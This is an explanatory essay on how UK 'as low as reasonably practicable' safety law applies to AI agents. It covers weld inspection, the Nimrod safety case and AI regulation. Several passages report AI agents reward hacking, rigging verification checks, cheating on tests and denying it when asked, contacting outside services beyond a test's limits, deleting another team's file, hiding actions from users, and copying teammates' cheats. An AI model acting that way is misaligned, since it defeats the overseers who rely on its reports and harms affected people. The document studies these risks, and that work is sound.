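An AI tool can help with a search even if most of its suggestions are poor. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a safety consultancy's report for ONR, makes this point about engineering design. If ordinary software can check every proposal, an AI system needs to produce only one good design among many failures. Similarly, an engineer at the drone company could reject fifty bad ideas in an afternoon and keep the river route.

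But checking the suggestions doesn't reveal what is missing from them. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for arguing that autonomous systems are safe, expect a hazard analysis to identify all relevant scenarios and all potential controls. A long list from a language model is weak evidence that it has done so. Adelard recommends a structured search, in which engineers describe the system from several angles, including its equipment, its supply chain and the tasks people perform. They then apply prompts such as "more" or "less" to each description, for example to ask what would happen if a sensor reading were too high. An AI tool could work through thousands of these combinations, but engineers would still have to describe the system correctly first.

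The sensor whose price fell in the warehouse example is an easier case. A tool that checked suppliers' prices every month would probably have found the lower price, and a manager could have confirmed it by phone.

### Choices an agent repeats

Suppose an automated vehicle is approaching a walkway, and slowing down would cost 3p in lost output. With a penalty of £600,000 per injury, slowing is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an injury by more than 1 in 20 million, because £600,000 divided by 20 million is 3p. If the walkway is empty, slowing might lower the chance by only 1 in a billion, so the vehicle carries on. If someone is standing beside it, the reduction might be 1 in a million, and the vehicle slows down.

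No manager could make this comparison thousands of times a day. A single speed limit would be either too slow when the walkway is empty or too fast when it is occupied, so the trained policy may be safer and more productive than a fixed limit.

Adelard calls this kind of role "limited control". The AI system might operate one actuator, such as a valve, or adjust a setting within limits people have chosen, while an operator can intervene. Systems that only provide information or advice are below this level, and fully autonomous systems that plan complex sequences of actions are above it. Adelard recommends working out how to justify systems up to limited control before attempting full autonomy. An autonomous system needs broad goals, which are easy to get wrong in unusual situations where a human reader would understand what the writer meant.

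Safe limits alone do not make the risk ALARP. Adelard observes that if every permitted speed is safe enough, a random number generator could choose among them without causing an immediate hazard. Such limits help show that the risk is tolerable, but the company must also show that using the AI system is preferable to the conventional alternatives. If a simple rule based on a light beam across the walkway worked just as well, the agent would be hard to justify.

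Long before an agent meets a hazard, developers also choose how it will react. Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, suggest that the public may therefore expect more of an automated vehicle than of a human driver, who has to decide under extreme time pressure.

### Conditions for handing over the choice

A company has good grounds for delegating a repeated choice to an agent if five conditions hold:

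- The harm signal, meaning the number that stands for harm in the objective, measures the real harm.
- The agent cannot alter that signal.
- The duty holder set the weight on harm.
- The operating conditions match those assumed in training.
- Someone monitors the results and can intervene.

Injuries are rare, so engineers often train an agent on something easier to count, such as hard braking, which often precedes a collision. But if they penalize hard braking, the agent can improve its score by braking less, even when someone steps in front of it. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a similar weakness in safety arguments. An engineer may replace the claim that a system is safe with the claim that it meets a set of requirements, but must then justify the assumption that a system meeting those requirements is safe. Engineers who train an agent on a substitute for injuries must likewise justify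 the assumption that the substitute tracks harm.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* used invented tasks to study agents that exploit a bad signal. In one scenario from its *Appendices*, a drone searching for fires earns one point for each hotspot it detects and loses 100 points if a particular phrase appears in its log file. There are no hotspots, but the flight path passes over stored ethanol. An agent could earn points by setting the ethanol alight and detecting the hotspots, and it would avoid the penalty if the phrase stayed out of the log. The penalty looks like a safety constraint but depends on the log's text, which has no direct connection with the fire.

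NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "reward hacking" for unintended solutions that earn a high reward during training. The fine-tuning study suggests that developers should not ignore minor cases. After researchers trained models to exploit scoring rules in tasks where this caused minor harm, the rate at which they successfully did so in tasks involving serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. The tasks had similar structures, which may have helped the behavior transfer. The models were versions of GPT-4.1, which is now outdated.

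### How often agents game the measure

An agent that can only choose a speed cannot edit the accident log, but one that writes code or manages files can often interfere with the check on its work. For example, MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a model reasoning that it could make a verification function "always return true".

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one run, a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared store, and the agent deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent achieved its goal but harmed people the goal did not mention.

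| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in the table may be due to chance, but the difference between the top and the bottom is far too large for that. Switching to a better model is itself a risk-reduction measure for a company that already uses one of the worse ones, and perhaps a cheap one. Even at 0.8%, an agent doing 1,000 tasks like these would cheat about eight times.

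Instructions can reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Without a warning, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A company that relied on the pass rate would have greatly overestimated what the models could do. Strict instructions that listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. A warning takes almost no effort to add, so a duty holder would have little excuse for leaving it out. But the instructions increased cheating in four of the models, so the duty holder would need to test the warning on the model it uses.

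These experiments tested language-model agents with access to files, code or networks, and some tasks gave them unusual opportunities to cheat, so the results are poor evidence of how often a vehicle's speed controller would exploit its objective. They are more relevant to the AI tools in the table that search for measures or draft the company's records. If a manager asks such a tool to show that no cheaper precaution exists, a short and careless search may satisfy the request as well as a thorough one. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute warns that cheating could mislead users when success is hard to verify, and a claim to have found every reasonably practicable measure is very hard to verify.

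### Weights, surroundings and monitoring

The duty holder has to set the weight on harm because choosing it is part of the legal judgment, and because an agent that could lower its own penalty would have no reason to be careful. A single weight also leaves out who bears the risk. Menon and Alexander imagine an automated vehicle that has fewer collisions than human drivers but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it cannot avoid a collision. Total harm falls, but smaller pedestrians bear a larger share of it. They argue that a company must explicitly justify moving risk from some people to others, even if the total risk falls.

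Menon and Alexander distinguish two ways to reduce a system's risks. One seeks a similar reduction in every risk, while the other concentrates on the worst risks until all are at a similar level. Either could produce an ALARP result for the system as a whole. The drone company might face this choice if one route exposes a few houses to many flights and another spreads the same flights over a whole town. An objective that adds up expected harm would score the two routes equally if the totals matched.

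An agent also needs surroundings like those in its training data. Adelard warns that performance can deteriorate when sensors wear out or the mix of inputs changes, even if each input stays within its permitted range. Monitors for detecting unfamiliar inputs are still unreliable, and engineers should not treat a model's confidence score as a probability. Controlling the surroundings is sometimes easier. For example, it may be hard to determine with software whether a camera image is bright enough for safe driving, but a company can install more lamps and a light meter.

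When a model is retrained, a small change in the data can alter its behaviour in situations that seem unrelated to that change. The company therefore has to repeat much of its testing after an update that would need only a limited check in conventional software.

Monitoring must not depend entirely on the agent's own account. In July 2026 AISI published tests of five OpenAI and Anthropic models on simulated hacking tasks with clear rules. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs for each model. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models did not admit cheating when researchers asked. Reading the models' written reasoning did not expose every case either. In one run, a set-up error had made the task impossible,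 and the model kept trying until it contacted internet services outside AISI's systems. AISI learned of the attempt from a separate security alert and found no damage.

Such behaviour also occurs outside tests. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from METR, which evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to hide something. The catalogue collects only incidents, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

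A company with many agents has to consider how they affect one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing the system accept a teammate's cheat, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected it. A supervisor who blocks a bad solution may therefore also need to remove it from the shared record before other agents copy it.

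Adelard adds that a monitor is useful only with a plan for what happens after an alarm. A vehicle in a warehouse can usually stop, but a drone over a crowd can't, so the company needs to arrange a safe landing place or a trained pilot before the flight.

### A classifier for weld X-rays

The weld study by Di Francesco and colleagues applies several of these steps to a real classifier. Sorting X-ray images into four categories is a repeated choice from a fixed list, so it is a good candidate for training. Of the 246 test images, 169 showed defective welds. The classifier labelled nine of these as sound; two had cracks and seven had porosity (small holes in the metal). It also reported defects in five of the 77 sound welds.

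The study compared three ways of using the classifier. An inspector could examine every image, at £350 each. The company could rely on the classifier alone. In the hybrid option, the inspector would examine only the images that the classifier labelled as showing cracks or lack of penetration (weld metal not filling the joint). The study then combined the classifier's error rates with assumed costs for inspections, repairs and failures.

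| True condition of the weld | Inspector only | Classifier only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds because the inspector prevents some unnecessary repairs, but the inspector alone is cheapest for every kind of defect. The hybrid doesn't correct the classifier's most dangerous mistake, which is classifying a defective weld as sound, because the inspector never sees welds classified as sound.

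The best choice therefore depends on the percentage of welds that are sound. If porosity is the only defect, the hybrid has the lowest expected cost when more than 82.4% of welds are sound. The threshold is 87.2% if cracking is the only defect, and about 84.5% for an equal mix of the three defects.

This rule does not include the law's weighting towards safety, because it counts £1 of expected failure cost the same as £1 spent on inspection. Suppose 90% of welds are sound and the rest are cracked. After allowing for the small sample, the study's method gives the classifier about a 4.4% chance of missing a crack, and an unrepaired crack costs £48,750 on average. The expected loss from missed cracks is then

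0.10 × 0.044 × £48,750 ≈ £215 per weld

Having the inspector examine every image would avoid this loss but would cost about £280 more per weld in inspections and repairs. A company minimizing total cost would therefore choose the hybrid. But the extra cost is only 1.3 times the benefit, so a company using a disproportion factor of 3 would have to keep the inspector for every image. The hybrid would become acceptable only when about 95% of welds were sound with a factor of 3, or nearly 99% with a factor of 10. The calculations using these factors treat the whole cost of a failure as harm to people, but the study does not separate injuries from other losses. If much of the cost were damaged equipment, the thresholds would be lower.

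The study also assumes that the inspector never makes a mistake, which shifts the result in the opposite direction. It acknowledges that this is unrealistic but uses it as the hardest standard for the classifier to meet. Real inspectors get tired and miss defects, so examining every image by hand would prevent fewer failures than the table implies. The same method can use realistic error rates if the company measures them.

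The company would also have to estimate the proportion of sound welds on its own project and consider arrangements other than the three in the study. An inspector could examine a sample of the welds that the classifier passes, or engineers could set the classifier to refer more doubtful images. Di Francesco and colleagues warn that the best arrangement may change as conditions drift or the company retrains the model. If a new steel supplier raised the proportion of defective welds from 5% to 20%, the hybrid would no longer be cheapest for any of the three mixes of defects, even without a weighting towards safety.

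## Which decisions must stay with people in the organization?

If a new supplier's steel had more defects, somebody at the welding company would have to decide whether the inspector should go back to examining every image. The classifier can't make that decision, because it can only put one of four labels on an X-ray. But the 1974 Act does not require a human to make it. The Act places the duty on the company and lets it organize its own decisions.

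A company may keep a decision with people because the law holds the company responsible for it, because the agent lacks the necessary options or information, or because the agent's objective would reward a bad decision. More capable software can fix a lack of information, but a conflict with the objective remains until somebody changes the objective, and only Parliament can change the legal responsibility.

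| Decision | Main reason for keeping it with people | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| How much weight to give harm | Conflict: a lower weight gives the agent a higher score | A weighting towards safety that the company can defend |
| Which measures outside the agent to consider | Options: the agent can choose only among its own actions | Every reasonably practicable measure, whoever thinks of it |
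| Whether to deploy or withdraw the agent | Conflict: an agent earns no reward while it is switched off | An end to the activity if the company cannot run it lawfully |
| Who accepts the residual risk | Law: the company cannot pass its duty to anyone else | An answerable duty holder, but not a named signatory |
| What to investigate | Information: the agent may have no sign that anything is wrong | The knowledge that a reasonable company would have |
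| What reopens the decision | Information: a fixed policy does not register new prices or warnings | A review when the risk assessment may be out of date |

Accepting residual risk is the only one of the six decisions that stays with the organization mainly because of the law. Keeping a person in charge of the other five is prudent, but a company would not break the 1974 Act merely by letting software make them. It would break the Act if the software left out a reasonably practicable measure. A company with no human safety staff would have a separate problem, because the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 require employers to appoint competent people to help them comply.

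### Setting the weight and listing the measures

In the warehouse with the barrier, the penalized agent chose medium speed and scored £472,000. If it could set its own penalty to zero, it would choose the very fast speed and score £510,000, with three times as many injuries. The courts' test limits how low a company can set the weight, but no statute requires a person to enter the number. A company could use a separate language model to propose a disproportion factor from published guidance, provided the company could defend the result.

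The weight also affects who bears a risk. In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, a 2024 naval engineering paper, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues imagine an AI system in charge of a warship's machinery. It detects a fire and estimates that the engineers in the compartment can neither put it out nor escape before it reaches a leaking fuel valve. The system seals the compartment and releases a gas that removes the oxygen, killing the engineers but saving the ship. A human chief engineer might do the same, but would have to answer for it. The AI system's decision depends on weights or training examples that somebody chose months earlier, perhaps without ever thinking of this case.

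Menon and Alexander discuss the more ordinary example of an automated car that keeps closer to a small car than to a truck, as human drivers often do. This protects the automated car's passengers and puts more of the risk on the people in the small car.

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) suggests a way for people to settle such questions before deployment. Engineers, experienced drivers and lawyers would take difficult cases from simulation, such as whether a car should cross a solid line to get round an obstacle. They would compare their judgment of each case with their general principles and revise either one until the two were consistent. Nobody on the team should gain personally from the answer. This matters for ALARP too, because a manager whose bonus depends on output has much the same conflict as the agent.

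For measures outside the agent, the difficulty is usually that the list of options is too short, as with the warehouse barrier. A project team is most likely to leave out the option of a simpler machine, since everyone on the team is there to build the agent. Spayne and colleagues therefore include a go/no-go step, where the organization asks whether the system needs to be autonomous at all, given the cost.

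### Stopping, investigating and reopening

For the warehouse agent, stopping all the vehicles scores zero. Suppose the company had underestimated injuries at every speed by the same factor, and an engineer gave the agent the corrected figures. The agent would slow the vehicles, but it would not stop them until injuries were about 31 times the estimate. By then even slow driving would cause 0.78 injuries a year. HSE might well call that risk intolerable, and it does not let a company use profits to justify an intolerable risk, but the agent would keep weighing injuries against profits.

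The company can still let the agent, or a simple sensor, stop a vehicle at any moment, because a needless stop in a warehouse does little harm. A person should decide whether to restart after an alarm, because whoever decides needs to know why the alarm went off.

The decision to accept the residual risk has the clearest legal basis for staying with people, because the company cannot transfer its duty. A court can also convict a director or manager under section 37 of the 1974 Act if the company committed its offence with that person's consent or connivance, or through that person's neglect. The Act does not require anyone to sign for the remaining risk, so organizations that ask for a signature do so by choice.

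The information needed to decide what to investigate often reaches people first. A cleaner who sees a vehicle brush past a colleague can tell a supervisor, but the policy receives that report only if somebody turns it into data. The 1999 Regulations require employers to review a risk assessment if they have reason to suspect it is no longer valid or if circumstances have changed significantly. The Ministry of Defence's *ALARP Leaflet* (2013) similarly explains that people who tolerate a risk must keep it under review and reduce it further when they can.

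A company can make a decision easier to reopen by recording at the time what would trigger a review. When the warehouse company refuses the £40,000 sensor, it has already applied its disproportion factor and valued the sensor at £12,000 a year. It could record that it will reconsider if it receives a quotation below £12,000. The £8,000 offer would then trigger a review automatically. Other sensible triggers are an injury, a near miss, a retrained policy and a new kind of load.

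### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, examined how the Ministry of Defence and its contractors came to approve the aircraft as safe. Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct.

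According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the valve that released the fuel and the duct that ignited it were both working as designed. The design put them close together, so a fire could start without any part failing.

The ministry had required safety cases for military aircraft since September 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and the ministry's own project team completed the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manual lists what the safety case got wrong.

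| Claim in the safety case | Actual condition |
|---|---|
| A system detected and suppressed fires in the area | The area had neither detection nor suppression |
| The hot-air duct operated only during engine start | Crews used it routinely throughout flights |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some ducting had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight |

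BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard that destroyed XV230. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that the work was complete. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed them off without reading any of them. The project team later categorized the fire hazard as "Tolerable", which the Review says it plainly was not. Under HSE's framework, a risk in the middle region is tolerable only if it is ALARP, and nobody had done the work to show that this one was. The Military Aviation Authority states that the safety case "had not reduced the Risks to the Nimrod fleet to ALARP".

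In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the ministry signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, could have corrected the error about the duct immediately, but they had played no part in writing the safety case and very few knew it existed. People could view the full document only from one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.

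According to the Review, everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. Cost cuts and reorganization made this worse. The Review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes a target of cutting the defence logistics organization's costs by 20% in five years. In 1998 an airworthiness team had warned that the Nimrod force was trying to keep up its work with far fewer people. In the notes of a meeting about it, the warning was dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The ministry also removed a tier of senior officers from the chain that delegated airworthiness. The leader of the project team told the inquiry that he then felt "abandoned". The Review concludes that these pressures partly explain what happened but do not excuse it.

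### Named duty holders

The ministry responded by setting up the Military Aviation Authority as an independent regulator, according to DE&S, its equipment and support organization. It also built a system of "duty holders", who in defence are named individuals. The ministry still owes the statutory duty as an employer. Within the ministry, the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1020* makes each aviation duty holder responsible for ensuring that risk to life from flying in their area is ALARP and tolerable.

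The Ministry of Defence's *S&EP Leaflet 09/2015* (2024) sets out senior, operating and delivery duty holders, so a risk that is too serious for one person goes to someone more senior. An earlier version of the Ministry's *JSP 815 Element 5* describes the aim of the duty holder system as a clear structure of trained, competent and empowered people. It requires the system for activities with a foreseeable risk to life if, for example, the ordinary arrangements are inadequate.

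Several rules support those individuals:

- A manager must pass a risk upwards if it exceeds the level that the manager may accept, under the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026).
- Any risk that a manager cannot reduce to ALARP also goes up the chain of command, under the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Annex E* (2026).
- Those in control may pause or end an activity when its risk is no longer ALARP and tolerable, under the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 5* (2026).
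- On deployments, people may have to reassess risks as threats emerge, under the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Annex C* (2026).

Whoever has the power to stop operations must judge whether to ground equipment; grounding is not automatic. At the inquest into the Nimrod deaths, the coroner recommended grounding the fleet until the ministry had made certain repairs. The Review held that he had misunderstood ALARP.

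DE&S (2025) gives its signatories personal letters of delegation and warns that work could stop if one of them became unable to act. A company that copies this system therefore needs deputies with the same training and authority. These are defence rules, so private companies don't have to follow them, but the drone company could adopt most of them by naming one person to accept the risk of a route and another to decide when the first cannot.

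### Does the system suit AI?

Spayne and colleagues doubt that defence duty holders can currently handle autonomous systems. The navy normally assesses whether equipment is safe to operate and, separately, whether its crew operate it safely. Civilian road safety is divided the same way, with a roadworthiness certificate for the car and a licence for the driver. An autonomous vessel does part of the crew's job, but the authorities that certify equipment cannot assess its decisions with their usual software methods, and the authorities that train sailors are not equipped to check training data.

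The paper proposes a third finding, that a system is "safe to operate itself safely". Specialists would examine the training data, the simulated environment and the other systems it might interact with. At first the system would receive only interim accreditation for a particular environment. It could earn full accreditation through a long record of safe operation, and the organization could withdraw it at any time.

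These are preliminary conclusions from doctoral research, and interviews with duty holders and engineers about the model were still under way when the paper appeared. The model's most useful feature is the power to withdraw accreditation, because it keeps a person in charge after deployment. Relying on a long safe record is weaker because it provides little evidence about rare accidents, as the drone example showed, and retraining the policy can make it irrelevant.

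Duty holders also need to understand what they are accepting. In 20 interviews with ministry and industry staff, Spayne and colleagues found that most confused automated equipment, which follows fixed rules, with autonomous systems. They also judged it unviable to buy systems that were meant to be autonomous as a rule. AI has improved a lot since 2024, so this may no longer be true. But a more capable model does not by itself give a duty holder better evidence about how it will behave.

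### Gaps in responsibility and liability

Burton and colleagues explain how an autonomous system can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame. A person is morally responsible for an action only if it reflects their intentions (the control condition) and they understand the action and its likely consequences (the knowledge condition). An engineer who trained a vehicle may meet neither condition when it swerves unexpectedly, though ignorance that results from negligence doesn't excuse them.

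They also identify a gap in liability for compensation. If a careless human driver injures a warehouse worker, the employer is usually liable for the driver's negligence. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot be negligent in law. If an agent caused the injury, the worker would have to show that the company itself was careless, perhaps in selecting, updating or monitoring the system, which is harder to prove.

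The ALARP duty does not have the same gap, because it belongs to the company itself and a prosecutor does not need to find an employee who did something wrong. But a conviction would punish the company without giving the injured worker the damages a civil claim could.

Keeping decisions with people narrows the responsibility gap for the parts they actually control. If a manager sets the weight on harm, understands the evidence and could have refused to deploy, it is fair to hold that manager responsible for the weight and the deployment, but not for every turn the vehicle makes.

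A company that puts a supervisor beside an agent mainly so that someone will be at fault has not reduced the risk. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *What's my role?*, use the term "liability sink" for a human operator who absorbs the blame for outputs they did not create and may not understand. Ryan and colleagues recommend writing down during development who is responsible for which decision, action or omission, and then looking for responsibilities that nobody has, that several people have, or that nobody has communicated. This should catch problems like QinetiQ's part in the Nimrod safety case, where the company never clarified its role as independent adviser.

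### The case against human approval

People wrote and approved the Nimrod safety case without AI, and they still approved a fire suppression system that did not exist. Anyone who wants to keep ALARP decisions with people has to explain why future human approvals would be more reliable.

Inquiries have made similar complaints for decades. Haddon-Cave quotes evidence to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" without checking what was happening in practice. In 2009 the Review recommended short, proportionate documents written inside the organization. Seventeen years later the UK government was still complaining of excessively detailed, box-ticking safety cases in the nuclear industry. This shows how easily organizations fall back into this habit, though not that the defence reforms failed, because nuclear sites and military aircraft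 have different regulators.

Haddon-Cave says consultants sometimes padded safety cases to justify their invoices and give the reports a "thud factor". A language model can produce the same bulk in minutes, so a safety case's length is now even weaker evidence that anyone has thought about the risk.

People may also defer to automated advice. Burton and colleagues consider an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, while a doctor makes the final decision. They warn that doctors may come to rely on the system too much over time, and that busy doctors may have little incentive to override it. Their warning concerns foreseeable misuse and doesn't measure how often it happens. If it happens, the doctor remains formally responsible for a decision that the system has in effect made.

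An attentive reviewer can do harm too. In a made-up example, an agent makes 100,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer catches 80 of the errors but also overrides 1% of the good decisions. That leaves 20 of the agent's errors and adds 999 new ones. If a mistaken override is as harmful as a mistaken decision, the company has increased the harm from errors about tenfold by adding the review. The review could still be worthwhile if an override only stops a vehicle for a minute.

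Slow approval is another danger. If a better controller waits six months for a signature, workers spend those six months with the worse one.

### What makes a retained decision real

These objections are strongest against requiring people to approve every action, and weaker against reserving a few larger decisions for them, such as how much weight to give harm or whether to deploy, because a person can spend days on each of these. Even then, the person really makes the decision only if they have the power to refuse, access to the evidence and enough time, and must record their reasons.

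People with the power to refuse must be able to use it under financial pressure. If stopping the drones would cost the manager a bonus, the manager may never use the formal authority to stop them. In March 2026 the UK government said it expected leaders of nuclear operators and regulators to ask whether the people who manage risk are "properly empowered to make sensible judgements on tolerable risk". If not, those leaders were to consider moving the decisions or changing the decision-makers' mandate. Any company could ask the same questions before it deploys an agent.

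Access to evidence includes access to the people who use the equipment. Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable, but he wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" and give front-line operators and maintainers a major role in writing them. He also endorsed the advice that people should use a safety case to argue that the risks are controlled instead of to assert that the system is safe. At the warehouse, the approving manager should see the test failures, the measures the company rejected and an injury log that the agent cannot edit. The manager should also talk to someone who works near the vehicles.

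The time a manager can give each decision depends partly on how many they have to make. The leader of the Nimrod project team was managing budget cuts, a reorganization and aircraft in two wars while the safety case went through. A company that asks one manager for 200 approvals a week has probably already accepted that most will be given without proper review. It would do better to let the agent handle routine choices within agreed limits and send the manager only the cases that fall outside them.

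A recorded reason should explain the comparison, name the measures the company refused and state what would change the answer. "Reviewed and approved" does none of this. It helps if the manager writes down a provisional view before seeing the AI system's recommendation, because the record then shows whether the manager had one. The company can also test its approvers by putting a false claim, such as a mention of a sprinkler that does not exist, into a practice safety case and checking whether they notice the error.

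The objection still holds where nobody in the organization can judge the evidence. A manager with authority, time and a full set of training data may not know what to look for, and outside experts may disagree. If a tested system consistently makes a certain judgment better than the available people, asking them to second-guess it will probably make workers less safe. The company would do better to adopt the system's recommendation by default and have the manager focus on questions a manager can understand, such as how many people are exposed during the first trial, who can stop it, and which result would end it.

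## Where do the rules for AI place the duty, and could an AI system owe it?

The main rules for AI in Britain, Australia, the European Union and California place duties on companies and other organizations, not on AI systems. They differ on which organization owes the duty and how far it must reduce the risk.

| Rule | Who owes the duty | How far the risk must fall |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's 1974 Act | Employers, and suppliers of work equipment | So far as is reasonably practicable |
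| New South Wales's Digital Work Systems Act 2026 | The business that uses the system | So far as is reasonably practicable |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The company that answers for how the vehicle drives | At least to the level of a careful and competent human driver |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | The provider of a high-risk system | As far as technically feasible, and to an acceptable level |
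| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (2025) | Large developers | No set level; developers must follow their own published frameworks |

### Employers and their suppliers

According to HSE, the 1974 Act applies whatever technology a workplace uses, because it sets goals without prescribing how to reach them. If AI affects health and safety at work, the employer must assess the risk and reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable. This duty covers the risk of cyberattacks, so the warehouse company might have to secure the vehicles' software as well as fit the barrier.

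HSE wants AI to stop being a novel risk and is helping to develop benchmarks and international standards that companies can follow. Until a particular use of AI has recognized good practice, companies will more often have to work from first principles.

Section 6 of the 1974 Act also places duties on those who design, make or supply equipment for use at work, again only so far as is reasonably practicable. A manufacturer that sells the warehouse company a vehicle with a trained controller therefore owes a duty alongside that company. It is less clear whether section 6 covers a model that a developer sells as software alone, because Parliament wrote the section with physical equipment in mind.

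The Australian state of New South Wales has passed a law that names AI. It applies to any "digital work system", meaning an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or an online platform. SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* explains that the existing duty to protect workers covers risks from using these systems. A new section 21A also requires a business to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the way such a system allocates work does not put workers' health and safety at risk.

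NSW Parliament's original *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025* (2025) listed four things a business must consider: excessive workloads, unreasonable performance metrics, excessive surveillance and discriminatory decisions. The warehouse agent's penalty covers none of these. If the agent also assigned jobs to warehouse staff, it could keep vehicle injuries low while giving them more work than they could safely do. The £600,000 penalty would not discourage this unless an engineer had included injuries from overwork.

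Under the bill's wording, considering these risks is a duty in itself. A business that never considered them could be in breach even if its workers turned out to be safe.

OHS Reps' *NSW PASSES DIGITAL WORK SYSTEMS ACT 2026* quotes a statement that "managers are responsible for the human impact" when a business delegates tasks to a harmful algorithm. The new legal duties, however, fall on the business, which is usually a company.

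The Act will also let union officials with entry permits require a business to help them inspect a digital work system if they suspect a breach. They can already inspect such systems, but they will learn little from a file of network weights without help.

Most of the Act, including section 21A, had not come into force by mid-2026. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* says these provisions can start no earlier than one month after the regulator publishes guidelines on the inspection power. ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a review of Australia's model safety laws recommended a national strategy on AI at work. If the model laws later cover substantially the same matters, the state's minister must review the new provisions.

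### A company in place of the driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, rather than the software, responsible for how an authorized vehicle drives itself. Each vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", such as its manufacturer or software developer, which must be of good repute and good financial standing, and capable of carrying out its obligations. While the vehicle drives itself, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives.

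The Act's benchmark is a level of safety. The government must write safety principles that aim for authorized vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Suppose a company's cars already reach that level, and a cheap software change would prevent a tenth of the remaining collisions. The benchmark alone would not require the change, but ALARP would. Section 3 of the 1974 Act might still apply, since the company's business exposes other road users to risk.

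The benchmark can also be stricter than ALARP, because a car that drives worse than a careful human should not receive authorization even if its maker has no practicable way to improve it. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

### "As far as technically feasible"

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or has it developed and sells it under its own name. Article 9 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. The provider must reduce risks through design and development "as far as technically feasible", and the residual risk must be acceptable.

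The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act went further and would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) explains that this phrase comes from medical device law. In 2010 the Commission had objected to a standard that treated the phrase as similar to ALARP, and device manufacturers then had to reduce every risk without considering cost.

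The bodies that certify medical devices complained that nobody knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to put any analysis of economic impact in a separate document. A rule meant to keep cost out of safety decisions therefore encouraged companies to hide the comparison of cost and safety that they would have to justify openly under ALARP.

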